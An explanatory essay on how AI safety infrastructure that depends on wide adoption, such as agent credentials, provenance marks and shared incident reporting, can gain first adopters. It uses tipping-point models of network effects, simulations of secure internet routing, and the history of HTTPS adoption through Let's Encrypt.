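# How AI safety standards that need wide adoption gain their first adopters

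## What kinds of AI safety infrastructure depend on wide adoption?

AI safety infrastructure consists of shared tools, formats and records that surround AI systems, and does not include the training of any one system. Examples are signed records of where an image came from, identifiers for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a flight), model documentation in a common format and accident databases. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent infrastructure to traffic lights and emergency lanes, which shape how all drivers interact, whereas training improves one driver. Some AI safety infrastructure helps whoever installs it immediately, but much of it does little until many parties use it, even though someone has to adopt it first.

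Signed email is a simple case. A signature lets the receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, imagine a user, Bob, whose mail program checks signatures. Bob receives an unsigned email under Alice's name. If Alice signs all her mail, the email is a forgery and he should delete it, but if she has never signed anything, it may well be hers. Short of phoning her, Bob usually has no safe way to find out whether she signs her mail, so he needs one rule for all unsigned mail. Accepting it would let a forger get through by leaving off the signature, while refusing it would lose him mail from every honest correspondent who does not sign.

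Suppose Bob gets 100 honest messages and 10 forged ones, and forgers cannot fake a signature. If only 10 of the honest messages are signed, rejecting every unsigned message would block the 10 forgeries but also 90 honest messages. If more senders start signing and 95 of the honest messages are signed, Bob can block the same forgeries with the same software and lose only 5 honest messages, so rejecting unsigned messages starts to look sensible.

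Infrastructure that depends on wide adoption has a network effect, meaning its value to each user rises as others adopt it. The tipping point is the share of adopters above which joining is worthwhile for the next party without further help. An early adopter joins before that point, when the network's benefit alone does not justify joining. Ozment and Schechter build a formal model on these ideas, in which a technology can fail to attract a first user even though a whole group would gain by adopting it together.

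### Protocols, roles and tools

A protocol is a set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. A standard is a specification that many parties follow, whether or not a formal body approved it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the boundary as blurred, because protocols often become standards through use. Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that AI agents use to call outside tools such as databases. MCP spread without any law requiring its use. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, its competitor OpenAI supported it from March 2025, and by February 2026 there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents.

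Official backing without users achieves much less. In the 1980s the European Community, IBM and national telephone administrations endorsed OSI, a rival to the internet's protocols. Bucknall and colleagues write that by the early 1990s, many of the committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over the internet protocols that OSI was meant to replace.

Safety protocols mostly carry claims, such as which company an agent belongs to or how a model scored on a test. An issuer makes such a claim in signed, logged or documented form, and a relying party checks the claim and acts on it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, uses both terms. In it, the issuer may be the maker of a product or an outsider such as an auditor. A gatekeeper is a party that many others must pass through and that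 can refuse those who do not comply. Browser makers are the standard example, since a website that the main browsers refuse to open loses most of its visitors.

A verification layer is shared technical or institutional machinery that lets outsiders check claims about a system. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in operation, distinguishes monitoring, which tells a regulator what happened, from verification, which gives the regulator evidence that the monitoring report is true. Parts of such a layer exist for AI. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area and produce an attestation, a signed statement about what a system is, how its makers built it or what it did. An attestation could let a customer confirm which model produced an answer. Google sells cloud machines with such processors but, according to the survey, does not offer attestation for answers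 from its Gemini models.

Most of these systems rely on a few cryptographic tools, including digital signatures. The signer computes a signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signing does not keep the content secret. The *digital signature* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists what the receiver gets: evidence of who signed, evidence that the content is unchanged, and protection against a signer who later denies having signed.

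A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. NIST's *hash function* entry compares it to a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and if the method is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. People can therefore check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, and signing software normally signs the hash.

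A signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed, so a certificate is used to identify the holder. It is a small file containing a public key and the identity of the key's owner, signed by a certificate authority, a party that others already trust. NIST's *certificate* entry describes this as binding the key to the owner. On the web, the certificate names a site, such as a bank's, and the browser checks it when connecting.

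A public log is a record that anyone can read. Its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. Certificate Transparency applies this idea to website certificates. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours. The log's software combines the hashes of all entries, pair by pair, into a single hash, so any later change to an old entry would alter that hash and reveal the tampering. A bank can watch the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in its name.

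None of these tools ensures that a statement is true. If a developer signs a false test score, the signature is still valid. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) distinguishes integrity from truthfulness and warns that AI documentation without outside validation could be formally complete but unreliable. A log helps somewhat because it keeps false claims on the record, but Birkholz and colleagues concede that it makes dishonest issuers accountable without preventing them from making false claims.

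Outside validators can fail too. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 analysis by Edelman, which found that TRUSTe-certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Wide adoption of such a certification would have made the problem worse.

### When a safety measure pays off

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, examines why some internet protocols spread and others did not. With some protocols, the benefit exceeds the cost from the first day. With others, the benefit starts below the cost and grows as more parties join, so early adopters risk losing their investment if nobody follows. Thaler and Aboba think a protocol has a better chance if it brings some benefit when only one end of a connection changes.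 AI safety measures also differ in how much their benefit to early adopters depends on others joining.

A sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, benefits its adopter immediately and doesn't require any other company's agreement. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can change files only in the current project folder, and its internet traffic passes through a controlled relay. This gives developers some protection and saves them time, because the agent asks for permission less often. A year later, the rival agents Copilot, Codex and Cursor also had built-in sandboxes, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026). Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) describes separate tools that put several of these agents in a sandbox,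 and its simplest demonstration takes two commands.

Chan and colleagues also count rollbacks, tools that undo an agent's actions, among the measures that help even if few parties adopt them. This seems right for an agent's edits to its user's own files. But reversing a payment requires the bank and the merchant to cooperate, and Chan and colleagues expect resistance from businesses that cannot predict which orders will be reversed.

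Sandboxes also depend only partly on wide adoption. Many providers have their own interface, which ties an agent built for one of them to that provider. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* presented OpenSandbox, a project that offers a common interface. A sandbox's isolation protects a single user from the first day, while the common interface becomes more useful with each provider and agent developer that supports it.

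Agent identity systems are useful only if both agents and the parties they deal with adopt them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, describes an agent presenting a signed credential before a transaction and the other party checking it against a public registry in perhaps 100 to 300 milliseconds. The credential doesn't benefit its holder if sellers don't check it, and a seller who requires one turns away customers if few agents carry it. Provenance marks on images and video also depend on wide adoption, since a signed record of a picture's origin doesn't help a viewer whose platform strips it out or never displays it.

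Since March 2025, the MCP specification has included an optional way for a tool server to admit only authorised agents, which works only if both the server and the agent's software support it. The original method for registering an agent's software proved hard to implement correctly. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found a flaw in how 96.6% of the servers they tested handled it. In November 2025, the specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback for software that still depends on it.

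Model documentation is useful when buyers can compare it across developers, and incident reports are useful when companies pool them. If a developer reports on its own model in its own format, buyers have nothing to compare the report with. If companies keep their lists of accidents private, they can't learn from each other's. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes common rules for documenting and checking safety research, acknowledges that a laboratory that adopts the rules alone takes on the burden of disclosure and outside checks and gets nothing in return while its competitors abstain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has nevertheless facilitated an agreement among leading AI companies to share information.

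Two parties, such as an airline and an agent developer, are enough to start using agent credentials. Shared evaluation and incident reporting need more participants, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that their value depends on whether they cover the actors relevant to the hazard. For example, ten careful laboratories could share all their incident reports with one another and still not learn about an accident at an eleventh that doesn't take part.

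In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects companies to supply both sandboxes and identification protocols unprompted, because people will more readily use agents that they can control and that work with other services. He thinks companies are less likely to build shared monitoring for system-wide risks, since buyers seldom choose an agent for its effect on everybody else. Sandboxes have spread, as he expected. The spread of identification protocols looks less certain, because a company with good reason to build one may still have no reason to be the first to require customers to use it.

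Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that organisations short of money should concentrate on measures that work without wide adoption. That is reasonable advice for any one organisation, but if all of them follow it, nobody will build the measures that need wide adoption.

### Issuing, checking and acting

Adoption can be measured by how many parties issue a statement, how many check it, or how many act on the result. For email, these are the senders who sign their messages, the receivers whose software verifies the signatures, and the receivers who refuse messages that fail verification. Only refusal keeps forgeries out of the inbox. Even if every sender signed and every mail program checked, forgeries would still get through if a failed check only triggered a small warning that people ignored.

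Thaler and Aboba draw a related distinction between software that exists, software that somebody has installed and switched on, and software that people use. Their stages follow one technology over time, and they would allow five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure. Issuing, checking and acting, by contrast, often fall to different parties with different incentives. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) recommends dividing the work this way inside companies, as in financial auditing, with engineers producing evidence about an AI system, auditors validating it, and a board or committee deciding what follows. The division hardly matters for a sandbox, because the party that installs it also gets the result.

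Published adoption figures tend to count issuers, or something close to that, because statements are easy to find and checks leave few traces. The figure of 70,000 MCP servers counts what developers offer and doesn't show how many agents call them. Checking and acting can also rise suddenly where there is a gatekeeper. Chrome and Safari require at least two signed timestamps from certificate logs, so policy decisions at two companies apply this check for everyone who uses those browsers. AI incident reporting has had no such gatekeeper. In 2025, Chan and colleagues identified several civil-society databases that accepted reports of AI incidents, but no mechanism that committed a government or company to respond to them.

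## Why does nobody want to adopt first?

Ozment and Schechter ask when the users of an existing network, such as email, will add a security technology to it. Each user i has a fixed cost of adoption, c_i, and receives a benefit b_i(A), where A is the set of everyone who has adopted. The benefit can therefore depend on who the other adopters are as well as on how many there are. They assume the benefit never falls when more users adopt.

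A group gains from adoption if its members' total benefits exceed their total costs, even if some members lose. In the model, an adopter is a winner if its benefit b_i(A) is at least its cost c_i, and a loser otherwise. Suppose three firms each pay 10 to adopt, and their benefits are 18, 16 and 4. Together they gain 8, but the third firm loses 6 and would refuse if it had the choice. The two winners could pay it to join, and with only three firms they probably would. Ozment and Schechter think such payments are hard to arrange in a large network, because the winners' surplus is spread thinly over many users.

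Users in the model can see who has already adopted, can adopt instantly and pay no penalty for waiting. They therefore wait until the benefit exceeds the cost. For n users to adopt without outside help, there must be some order in which they can join such that

b_i(A_i) > c_i for every i from 1 to n,

where A_i is the set of the first i adopters, including user i. The condition is hardest to meet at i = 1, because someone has to gain from adopting alone. If nobody does, adoption never starts, even if everyone would be a winner once all had joined.

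Economists had met this problem in the telephone business. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, looked for stable groups of subscribers, in which nobody inside wants to leave and nobody outside wants to join. There are usually several such groups at a given price. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, illustrates this with two pairs of people, where each person wants to talk only to the other person in the pair. If the price is low enough, the service can settle with either pair, all four people or no subscribers. Having no subscribers is always stable if the service is useless to someone who has it alone.

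Katz and Shapiro (1985) and Farrell and Saloner (1985) studied choices that are costly to reverse, such as buying equipment, where buyers have to guess what others will do. In Ozment and Schechter's summary of this work, Katz and Shapiro argued that profit-seeking firms may not make their products compatible even when society would benefit. Farrell and Saloner attributed inertia to incomplete information. In their model, identical firms that know each other's interests always move to a better standard, but firms that are unsure of them may keep the old one.

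Liebowitz and Margolis objected that network effects are common but rarely cause markets to fail, since contracts, property rights or governments can deal with them. Ozment and Schechter counter with Saloner and Shepard's finding that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones. That finding is good evidence of a network effect but weaker evidence that the market failed.

Game theorists call a similar situation a stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes several hunters, and one who tries alone gets nothing. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) applies this to secure internet routing, where an organisation that deploys the technology alone bears the cost and gets no security from it. A hunter who is sure the others will join wants to join too. Free-riding among rivals is a different problem, because a free-rider prefers to stay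 out even when everyone else has joined.

### A worked example

To draw their curves, Ozment and Schechter assume that all users get the same benefit, which depends only on x, the fraction of users who have adopted. They use the formula B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), adapted from work by Odlyzko and Tilly, in which each new adopter adds a little less benefit than the one before. Here Q = e^M − 1, where M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted.

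Let M be 2, so that Q is about 6.39, and let adoption cost 1. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real technology. The last column of the table adds a cost of 1 − x, which applies to authentication.

| Share of users who have adopted | Benefit to each adopter | Cost of adopting | Cost if adopters must also cut off non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 1 | 1.90 |
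| 27% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 53% | 1.48 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Benefit equals cost when ln(1 + Qx) = 1, which gives x = (e − 1)/(e² − 1), or about 27%. In a network of 1,000 users, the hundredth adopter would get a benefit of 0.49 at a cost of 1, so nobody volunteers to be the hundredth. For the three-hundredth adopter and everyone after, the benefit would exceed the cost. If all 1,000 joined, each would be better off by 1. Halving the cost to 0.5 lowers the tipping point to about 10%.

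The tipping point depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under Metcalfe's law, an older rule that Ozment and Schechter also consider, a network's value to each user rises in a straight line with the number of other users. With the same cost and the same benefit at full adoption, the tipping point would be 50%. A standard's designers rarely know which curve applies, so the example is more useful for comparing remedies than for calculating a real tipping point.

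### Why authentication is harder

Authentication, or confirming who sent a message, has an additional cost. In the earlier email example, it protects Bob only if he cuts off everyone who doesn't sign. Suppose that cutting off non-adopters costs 1 − x, which is nearly as much as adoption itself at the start and falls to zero once everyone has joined. The tipping point is then where ln(1 + Qx) = 2 − x, at about 53% of users, roughly double the earlier figure, even though the technology is just as useful and costs the same to install.

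A trustworthy way to tell who has adopted removes the extra burden. If Bob can look up whether Alice signs all her mail, he can reject unsigned mail sent under her name and still accept unsigned mail from people who never sign. The tipping point then falls back to 27%. Ozment and Schechter proposed publishing this information through DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of domain names, but DNSSEC itself needed wide adoption.

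### Six ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter describe six remedies that raise the benefit of adopting, lower its cost, or bring in enough users together to pass the tipping point. *On incremental deployability* (2018) describes the similar aim of setting up institutions that change incentives so that a better technology can spread step by step.

A global mandate requires everyone to adopt and penalises those who don't. Escaping the penalty is an extra benefit, which raises the whole benefit curve. In the example, the first adopter gets almost nothing from the technology itself, so the penalty would have to be worth about 1 to make adopting worthwhile. A mandate also forces those who would lose by adopting to adopt, and Ozment and Schechter expect them to resist unless someone covers their costs. The two researchers rejected a mandate for internet security partly because the US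 government could not impose one abroad.

A partial mandate raises the benefit only for the users it covers, and it must cover enough of them for the others to follow voluntarily. In the example, a mandate on 30% of users would carry adoption past the tipping point. A mandate on 15% would give each covered user a benefit of 0.67 for a cost of 1, leaving them worse off and giving nobody else a reason to join them. Payment-card companies required online merchants to adopt HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, but by 2006 this had not led most other sites to adopt it.

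Bundling attaches the safety feature to something that users already want. If the addition is worth 0.5 to every user after its own costs, the tipping point falls from 27% to 10%, just as it does when the cost halves. If it is worth more than 1, even the first user benefits from adopting. The best additions are useful from the first day, because one that also depends on wide adoption adds the least value when there are few adopters, which is when added value is most needed.

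Adoption inside one organisation or group works when most of the benefit comes from use within it. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. A company with two offices could send faxes between them as soon as it bought two machines, whatever other companies did. As more companies bought machines, they could also fax each other.

Secure Shell (SSH) spread in a similar way. It lets someone control a distant computer over a protected connection, and it replaced older programs that exposed passwords to eavesdroppers. People mostly use it to reach their own organisation's computers, so one administrator could require it and the organisation would get nearly all the benefit immediately. The new command worked much like the old ones, so switching was easy. In a 2003 case study cited by Ozment and Schechter, Rosasco and Larochelle concluded that network effects had not been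 a significant obstacle.

SSH also faced the special difficulty of authentication. The user's program records how each computer proved its identity and checks for the same proof next time. This protects later connections if nobody attacked the first one. The method suits SSH because people keep returning to the same computers, and administrators could tell their staff about the change in other ways. It suits web browsers less well because they constantly connect to sites their users have never visited.

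A standard that succeeds inside organisations doesn't always spread beyond them. Companies used IPsec, a general system for protecting internet traffic, to connect staff to their own networks, but Ozment and Schechter found that this did little to increase its use elsewhere. A company's private connection gave outsiders no reason to install IPsec.

Users can coordinate so that none has to adopt alone. In the example, a coalition of 30% of users would give each member a benefit of 1.07 for a cost of 1. The remaining 0.07 has to cover finding partners, drafting an agreement and enforcing it. If these cost each member 0.1, the coalition would need about 31% of users. Coalitions are even harder to form when members can leave easily or would rather let a rival bear the cost.

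A subsidy lowers the cost curve. A government can pay individual adopters, for example through tax breaks, or fund free software that makes adoption cheaper for everyone. In the example network of 1,000 users, a funder could pay each new adopter the difference between its cost and its benefit when it joins. This would cost the funder about 112, and full adoption would leave the users better off by 1,000 in total. But the funder would have to know the curve. Schmalensee points out that nobody knows how much people would pay for a very new product, so nobody knows which outcomes are possible.

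Rohlfs considered two versions of this remedy: free service for a chosen group, and a low introductory price that rises as the network grows. He warned that even a temporary promotion could be ruinously expensive, and that the seller could not be sure the product was viable at all. A subsidy can also fail to cover some of the costs of adoption. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017; RFC 8170) lists staff training, operating tools, billing systems and legal work as expenses to consider in addition to hardware and software.

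Besides the six remedies, RFC 8170 mentions giving early adopters a long-term advantage, with Bitcoin as its example. Bitcoin pays new coins to the people who run it, and the payment for each block of transactions halves roughly every four years, so early participants received far more coins per block than later ones do. Those coins would be valuable if the currency succeeded, which gave people a reason to join while it was still of little practical use.

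A reward that gains most of its value only if the network grows, such as an early stake in a currency, needs less money at the start than a subsidy. But it won't attract anyone who expects the network to fail, and it requires something scarce to hand out. A safety standard could perhaps offer its first adopters seats on its governing body or permanently lower fees, but these would be worth much less than an early stake in a currency.

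### What the simple model leaves out

Adoption looks all or nothing if we assume that all users are alike. Rohlfs worked through a case in which the value people would place on the service if everyone subscribed is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price of 0.16, by his formula, the tipping point is 20% of the population and growth stops at 80%, because the remaining fifth value the service too little to pay for it.

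If the price is just over 0.25, the service loses all its users, even though about three-quarters of the population would pay that much for a full network. The least interested quarter leaves first, which makes the service less valuable to the next group, so they leave too, and so on. Ozment and Schechter concentrate on users who are deciding whether to join. In this case, even a standard with many adopters can lose them if it costs slightly too much to maintain.

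Another simplification is that the user who takes on the burden of adopting also gets the benefit. With email, the benefit can go to someone else. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked nine email administrators about the records that domain owners publish so that receivers can detect forged mail. One administrator explained that an email provider has little reason to publish these records, but wants everyone who writes to its customers to do so.

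The administrators' own systems fitted this description. Of the eight services that Hu and colleagues measured, seven checked incoming mail with all three protocols in the study, but only three published records for both of the protocols whose records were visible from outside. This is a tiny sample from about 4,000 requests, and the administrators who replied may not be typical. Still, it suggests that adoption can look much higher when measured by counting relying parties than by counting issuers. A remedy has to reward the issuer, and Hu and colleagues suggest that mail programs show a trust icon beside messages from verified senders.

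Some issuers may never reach a tipping point. A domain that sends no email can still appear as the sender of a forged message, so its owner helps others by publishing a record but gains only a somewhat better reputation. In the version of the model that Hu and colleagues drew for such domains, this benefit stays the same however many others adopt, so the owner needs some other reason to publish.

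Costs can also fall as a standard spreads, because software improves and consultants gain experience. If the cost in the worked example fell steadily from 1 for the first adopter to 0.5 at full adoption, the tipping point would drop from 27% to about 22%. This would help less than halving the cost for everyone, because the first adopters would still pay almost the full price.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy in which AI agents can do a great deal of work cheaply and people's capacity to check it is the bottleneck. Here too, each new case becomes cheaper to judge as a network settles more disputes and records more fraud. The paper also distinguishes a network's total activity, N, from its verified size, N_V = ρN, where ρ is the share of activity credibly authenticated as genuine.

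Suppose 40% of users appear to have adopted a standard, but only half of them actually have. The verified share is then 20%, which is below the worked example's tipping point of 27%, although a simple count would put the network well above it.

Catalini and colleagues' account of falling costs is less useful for starting a network, because the savings depend on past cases, which a new network doesn't have. They also only sketch the account, without estimating how quickly costs fall or calculating a tipping point. They do show that a company checks its AI's work too little when it bears only part of the harm from mistakes. Strict liability would give such a company a reason to check even if no other company did, much as a penalty does under a global mandate.

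Ozment and Schechter also assume that nobody becomes less interested in adopting as others join. That is reasonable for signed email but doubtful for protection against infection. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models computers that can infect one another with viruses and worms. The model has tipping points, but it also has free riders, and in some cases a better security product leads to less adoption. A plausible reason is that well-protected neighbours make an unprotected computer safer, so its owner has less reason to pay for protection.

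Expectations can matter as much as the current number of adopters. Suppose a user in the worked example must decide now and cannot reverse the decision. She thinks either everyone else will adopt, making the technology worth 2 to her, or nobody will, making it worth almost nothing. Adopting costs 1, so she can expect to gain from it if she thinks general adoption is more likely than not. A believable promise by a large company could persuade her before anyone has joined.

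Even complete confidence gives a potential adopter little reason to hurry if she loses nothing by waiting. Thaler notes that people often have a natural incentive to delay when adopting becomes worthwhile only after many others have done it. One administrator in the email study said that too few people had adopted the protocols for it to be worth his while to set them up.

Expectations also matter less when users can easily change their minds. Someone who buys a fax machine needs some confidence that others will buy one too. Schmalensee observes that if people could only rent fax machines, expectations would matter much less, because a disappointed user could return the machine. Similarly, a company needs less confidence that others will adopt a standard if it can drop the standard after a month than if it must rebuild its products to comply.

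### When a few adopters matter far more than the rest

In internet routing, it matters which networks adopt a security protocol, whereas the worked example treats any 27% of users as equivalent. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange information about which routes lead where, and a network can announce a false route by mistake or on purpose. Secure routing protocols let networks check these announcements, but a route is fully secure only if every network along it has adopted the protocol.

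In *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, Goldberg and Liu (2012) assume that a network's benefit from adopting a technology depends on how many other adopters it can reach through an unbroken chain of adopters. A thousand scattered adopters may be worth less to it than fifty connected ones. They look for the smallest group of early adopters that would lead everyone else to follow. Finding the smallest group is computationally hard, so they design a method that finds a reasonably small one.

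*Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) simulated the spread of secure routing on a map of about 36,000 networks. The simulation started with ten early adopters, less than 0.03% of all networks. Five were large sources of internet traffic, such as Google and Facebook, and five were among the best-connected carriers, such as AT&T and Verizon. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted secure routing and 65% of routes were secure. If all networks had counted equally, as in the worked example, ten adopters would have made almost no difference.

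Providers in Gill and colleagues' simulation adopted to win paying traffic from competitors, not to improve security. The simulation assumed that every adopter would prefer a secure route when two routes were otherwise equally good, so adopting could attract traffic. In one case, two providers competed to carry traffic from the carrier Sprint to the same small customer. One adopted and took the traffic, and three rounds later the other adopted to recover its losses. Providers also installed a simplified version for customers that carried no traffic for others, which brought in thousands of networks that would have had little reason to adopt on their own.

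The advantage of adopting early was temporary. One provider's traffic rose to more than 125% of its starting level after it adopted, then fell back as competitors caught up. At the end, only 8% of providers were more than 5% better off than at the start, but those that had not adopted had lost 13% on average. The fear of losing customers can therefore keep providers adopting after the early advantage is gone.

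The choice of early adopters mattered most when adoption was expensive. When providers would adopt only for a gain of at least 10%, starting with the five best-connected carriers led to more adoption than starting with 200 networks chosen at random. When they required a gain of 50%, even the 200 best-connected networks brought in only 53% of all networks, and almost all of these were small customers using the simplified version. About a fifth of providers never adopted under any of these conditions, because they faced no competition for their customers' traffic.

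In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, the network engineer Randy Bush (2011) disputed the simulation's standard assumption that providers prefer to send traffic through their customers rather than through peers, the networks they exchange traffic with free of charge. Several of the largest carriers had done the opposite for decades. Bush wanted evidence that the results did not depend on this assumption.

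Gill and colleagues say they cannot predict exactly how adoption would proceed, and their 85% figure is not a forecast. The advantage of well-connected carriers is easier to believe, because each has many customers to upgrade and many competitors that would notice if its traffic moved.

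## How did HTTPS grow from a minority of page loads to nearly all?

HTTPS adds encryption and certificate checks to HTTP, the web's basic protocol. Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect card payments and passwords. A website could adopt HTTPS without waiting for other sites, because its visitors' browsers already supported it. Yet in 2015 most page loads still used plain HTTP, which lets an attacker on the network read or alter a page on its way to the visitor.

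HTTPS has a network effect because browsers can be stricter with HTTP sites as more sites adopt HTTPS. A browser could not refuse HTTP pages while most honest sites still used HTTP, just as an email recipient could not reject unsigned email while most honest senders didn't sign.

By 2006, according to Ozment and Schechter, a partial mandate from card companies such as Visa and Mastercard had made HTTPS common among merchants and financial institutions. But there were fewer than 300,000 web server certificates, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. The comparison is rough, because many registered names have no website and one certificate can cover several names. Still, a ratio below 1% suggests the web was far from a tipping point.

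The mandate gave other sites little reason to adopt HTTPS, because a bookshop's certificate did not benefit a newspaper. Even the merchants were not fully protected. Browsers still used HTTP unless the address began with "https", and most secure sites kept an insecure page that redirected visitors to the secure one. An attacker could intercept the connection before the redirect, and most visitors could not reliably notice that the protection was missing.

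### What a certificate cost

In 2006, a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and encryption used a lot of computing power. The computing burden later became small, but certificates stayed expensive. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, in *Let's Encrypt* (2019), found that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. Prices ranged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. A certificate that also covered all of a domain's subdomains cost $766 on average.

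One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. This became a problem when many sites had to cancel and replace their certificates because of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

Getting and maintaining a certificate also took manual work. An administrator had to choose among confusing products, create a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, pay, and sometimes wait for days. Installing the certificate often took over an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process about a year later. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not open the site. Owners let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

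### How Let's Encrypt removed the cost

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically. It grew out of two similar projects, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and formed a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, to run the service. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015.

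Their main technical contribution was ACME, a protocol that lets a program on a web server obtain a certificate by itself:

1. The program opens an account by sending Let's Encrypt a public key.
2. It orders a certificate and lists the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random value and a choice of tests.
4. In the most common test, the program puts a file containing the random value at an agreed address on the website.
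5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file, which only somebody in control of the site should have been able to put there.
6. The program sends a formal request for the certificate, and Let's Encrypt issues it.

In the most common alternative test, the applicant adds a record to the domain's entry in the internet's directory of names. Either test shows only that the applicant controls the domain, so a phishing site can get a certificate too. Certbot, a free program from the EFF, also installs the certificate and changes the server's settings, steps that had confused many administrators.

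Let's Encrypt certificates expire after 90 days, while those from other authorities traditionally lasted a year or more. Administrators can still renew by hand, but few want to do so every three months, so the short lifetime pushes them to automate. ACME has no separate renewal procedure, so the program just orders a new certificate. The short lifetime seems to have worked as intended, since 2.2% of the popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate in January 2019, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

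Let's Encrypt needed browsers to accept its free certificates. Browsers accept a certificate only if they can trace it to an authority on a built-in list, and it can take years for an updated list to reach most devices. The nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt first tried to buy an authority's established place on the list, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, but never completed a purchase. In October 2014 it instead made an agreement with IdenTrust, an authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust signed the certificate that Let's Encrypt used to issue certificates to websites, a step known as cross-signing. Browsers that trusted IdenTrust then also trusted Let's Encrypt, so its certificates worked almost everywhere from the day the service opened.

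The cross-signature let websites adopt HTTPS without any change to their visitors' browsers. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, another system for authenticating websites, which required browsers and websites to change together.

The nonprofit spent about $3.0 million in 2018, two-thirds of it on staff, and had 13 full-time employees in May 2019. Akamai, Cisco, the EFF and Mozilla had funded its start, and corporate sponsors still provided 83% of its funding in 2018. Its unexpired certificates covered 155 million domain names in January 2019, so its 2018 spending came to about two cents per name, not counting donated services. Buying a separate certificate for each name at the 2015 average price would have cost over $27 billion a year. Automation therefore lowered the cost much more than the sponsors' money did. The sponsors also didn't have to work out how much each site valued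 HTTPS, as a funder paying adopters individually would.

### Hosting companies switched on HTTPS for their customers

Many small sites run on hosting companies' servers, where the companies control all the settings. Before Let's Encrypt, these companies often didn't offer HTTPS or asked customers to upload their own certificate, which few knew how to get. By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some switched on HTTPS for every customer. They added HTTPS to sites whose owners might never have adopted it on their own, much like the internet providers that upgraded their customers in Gill and colleagues' simulation of secure routing.

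The largest host was Unified Layer, the company behind Bluehost and HostGator, with nearly 34 million sites using Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of all such sites that were publicly accessible. The biggest companies that automatically gave every customer a certificate hosted 34% of these sites in total. Aas and colleagues think most of those companies would have found this difficult or impossible if they had to pay for each certificate.

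Let's Encrypt was much less common among popular sites. In January 2019, it served 58% of all domain names reachable over HTTPS, but only 35% of HTTPS sites in the top million, 20% in the top 100,000 and 5% in the top 1,000. The first site in the top 100 to use it was Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in July 2019. One likely reason is that over 83% of the top 100 used certificates that also verified the organisation behind the site, which Let's Encrypt doesn't offer.

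### Pressure from browsers and search engines

Meanwhile, gatekeepers were giving sites more reasons to adopt HTTPS. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists several. Google's search ranking began to favour HTTPS sites, although only as "a very lightweight signal". Browser makers reserved certain web features for HTTPS pages, which is a form of bundling. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began warning users not to enter passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. The US government also required HTTPS on federal websites, which was another partial mandate.

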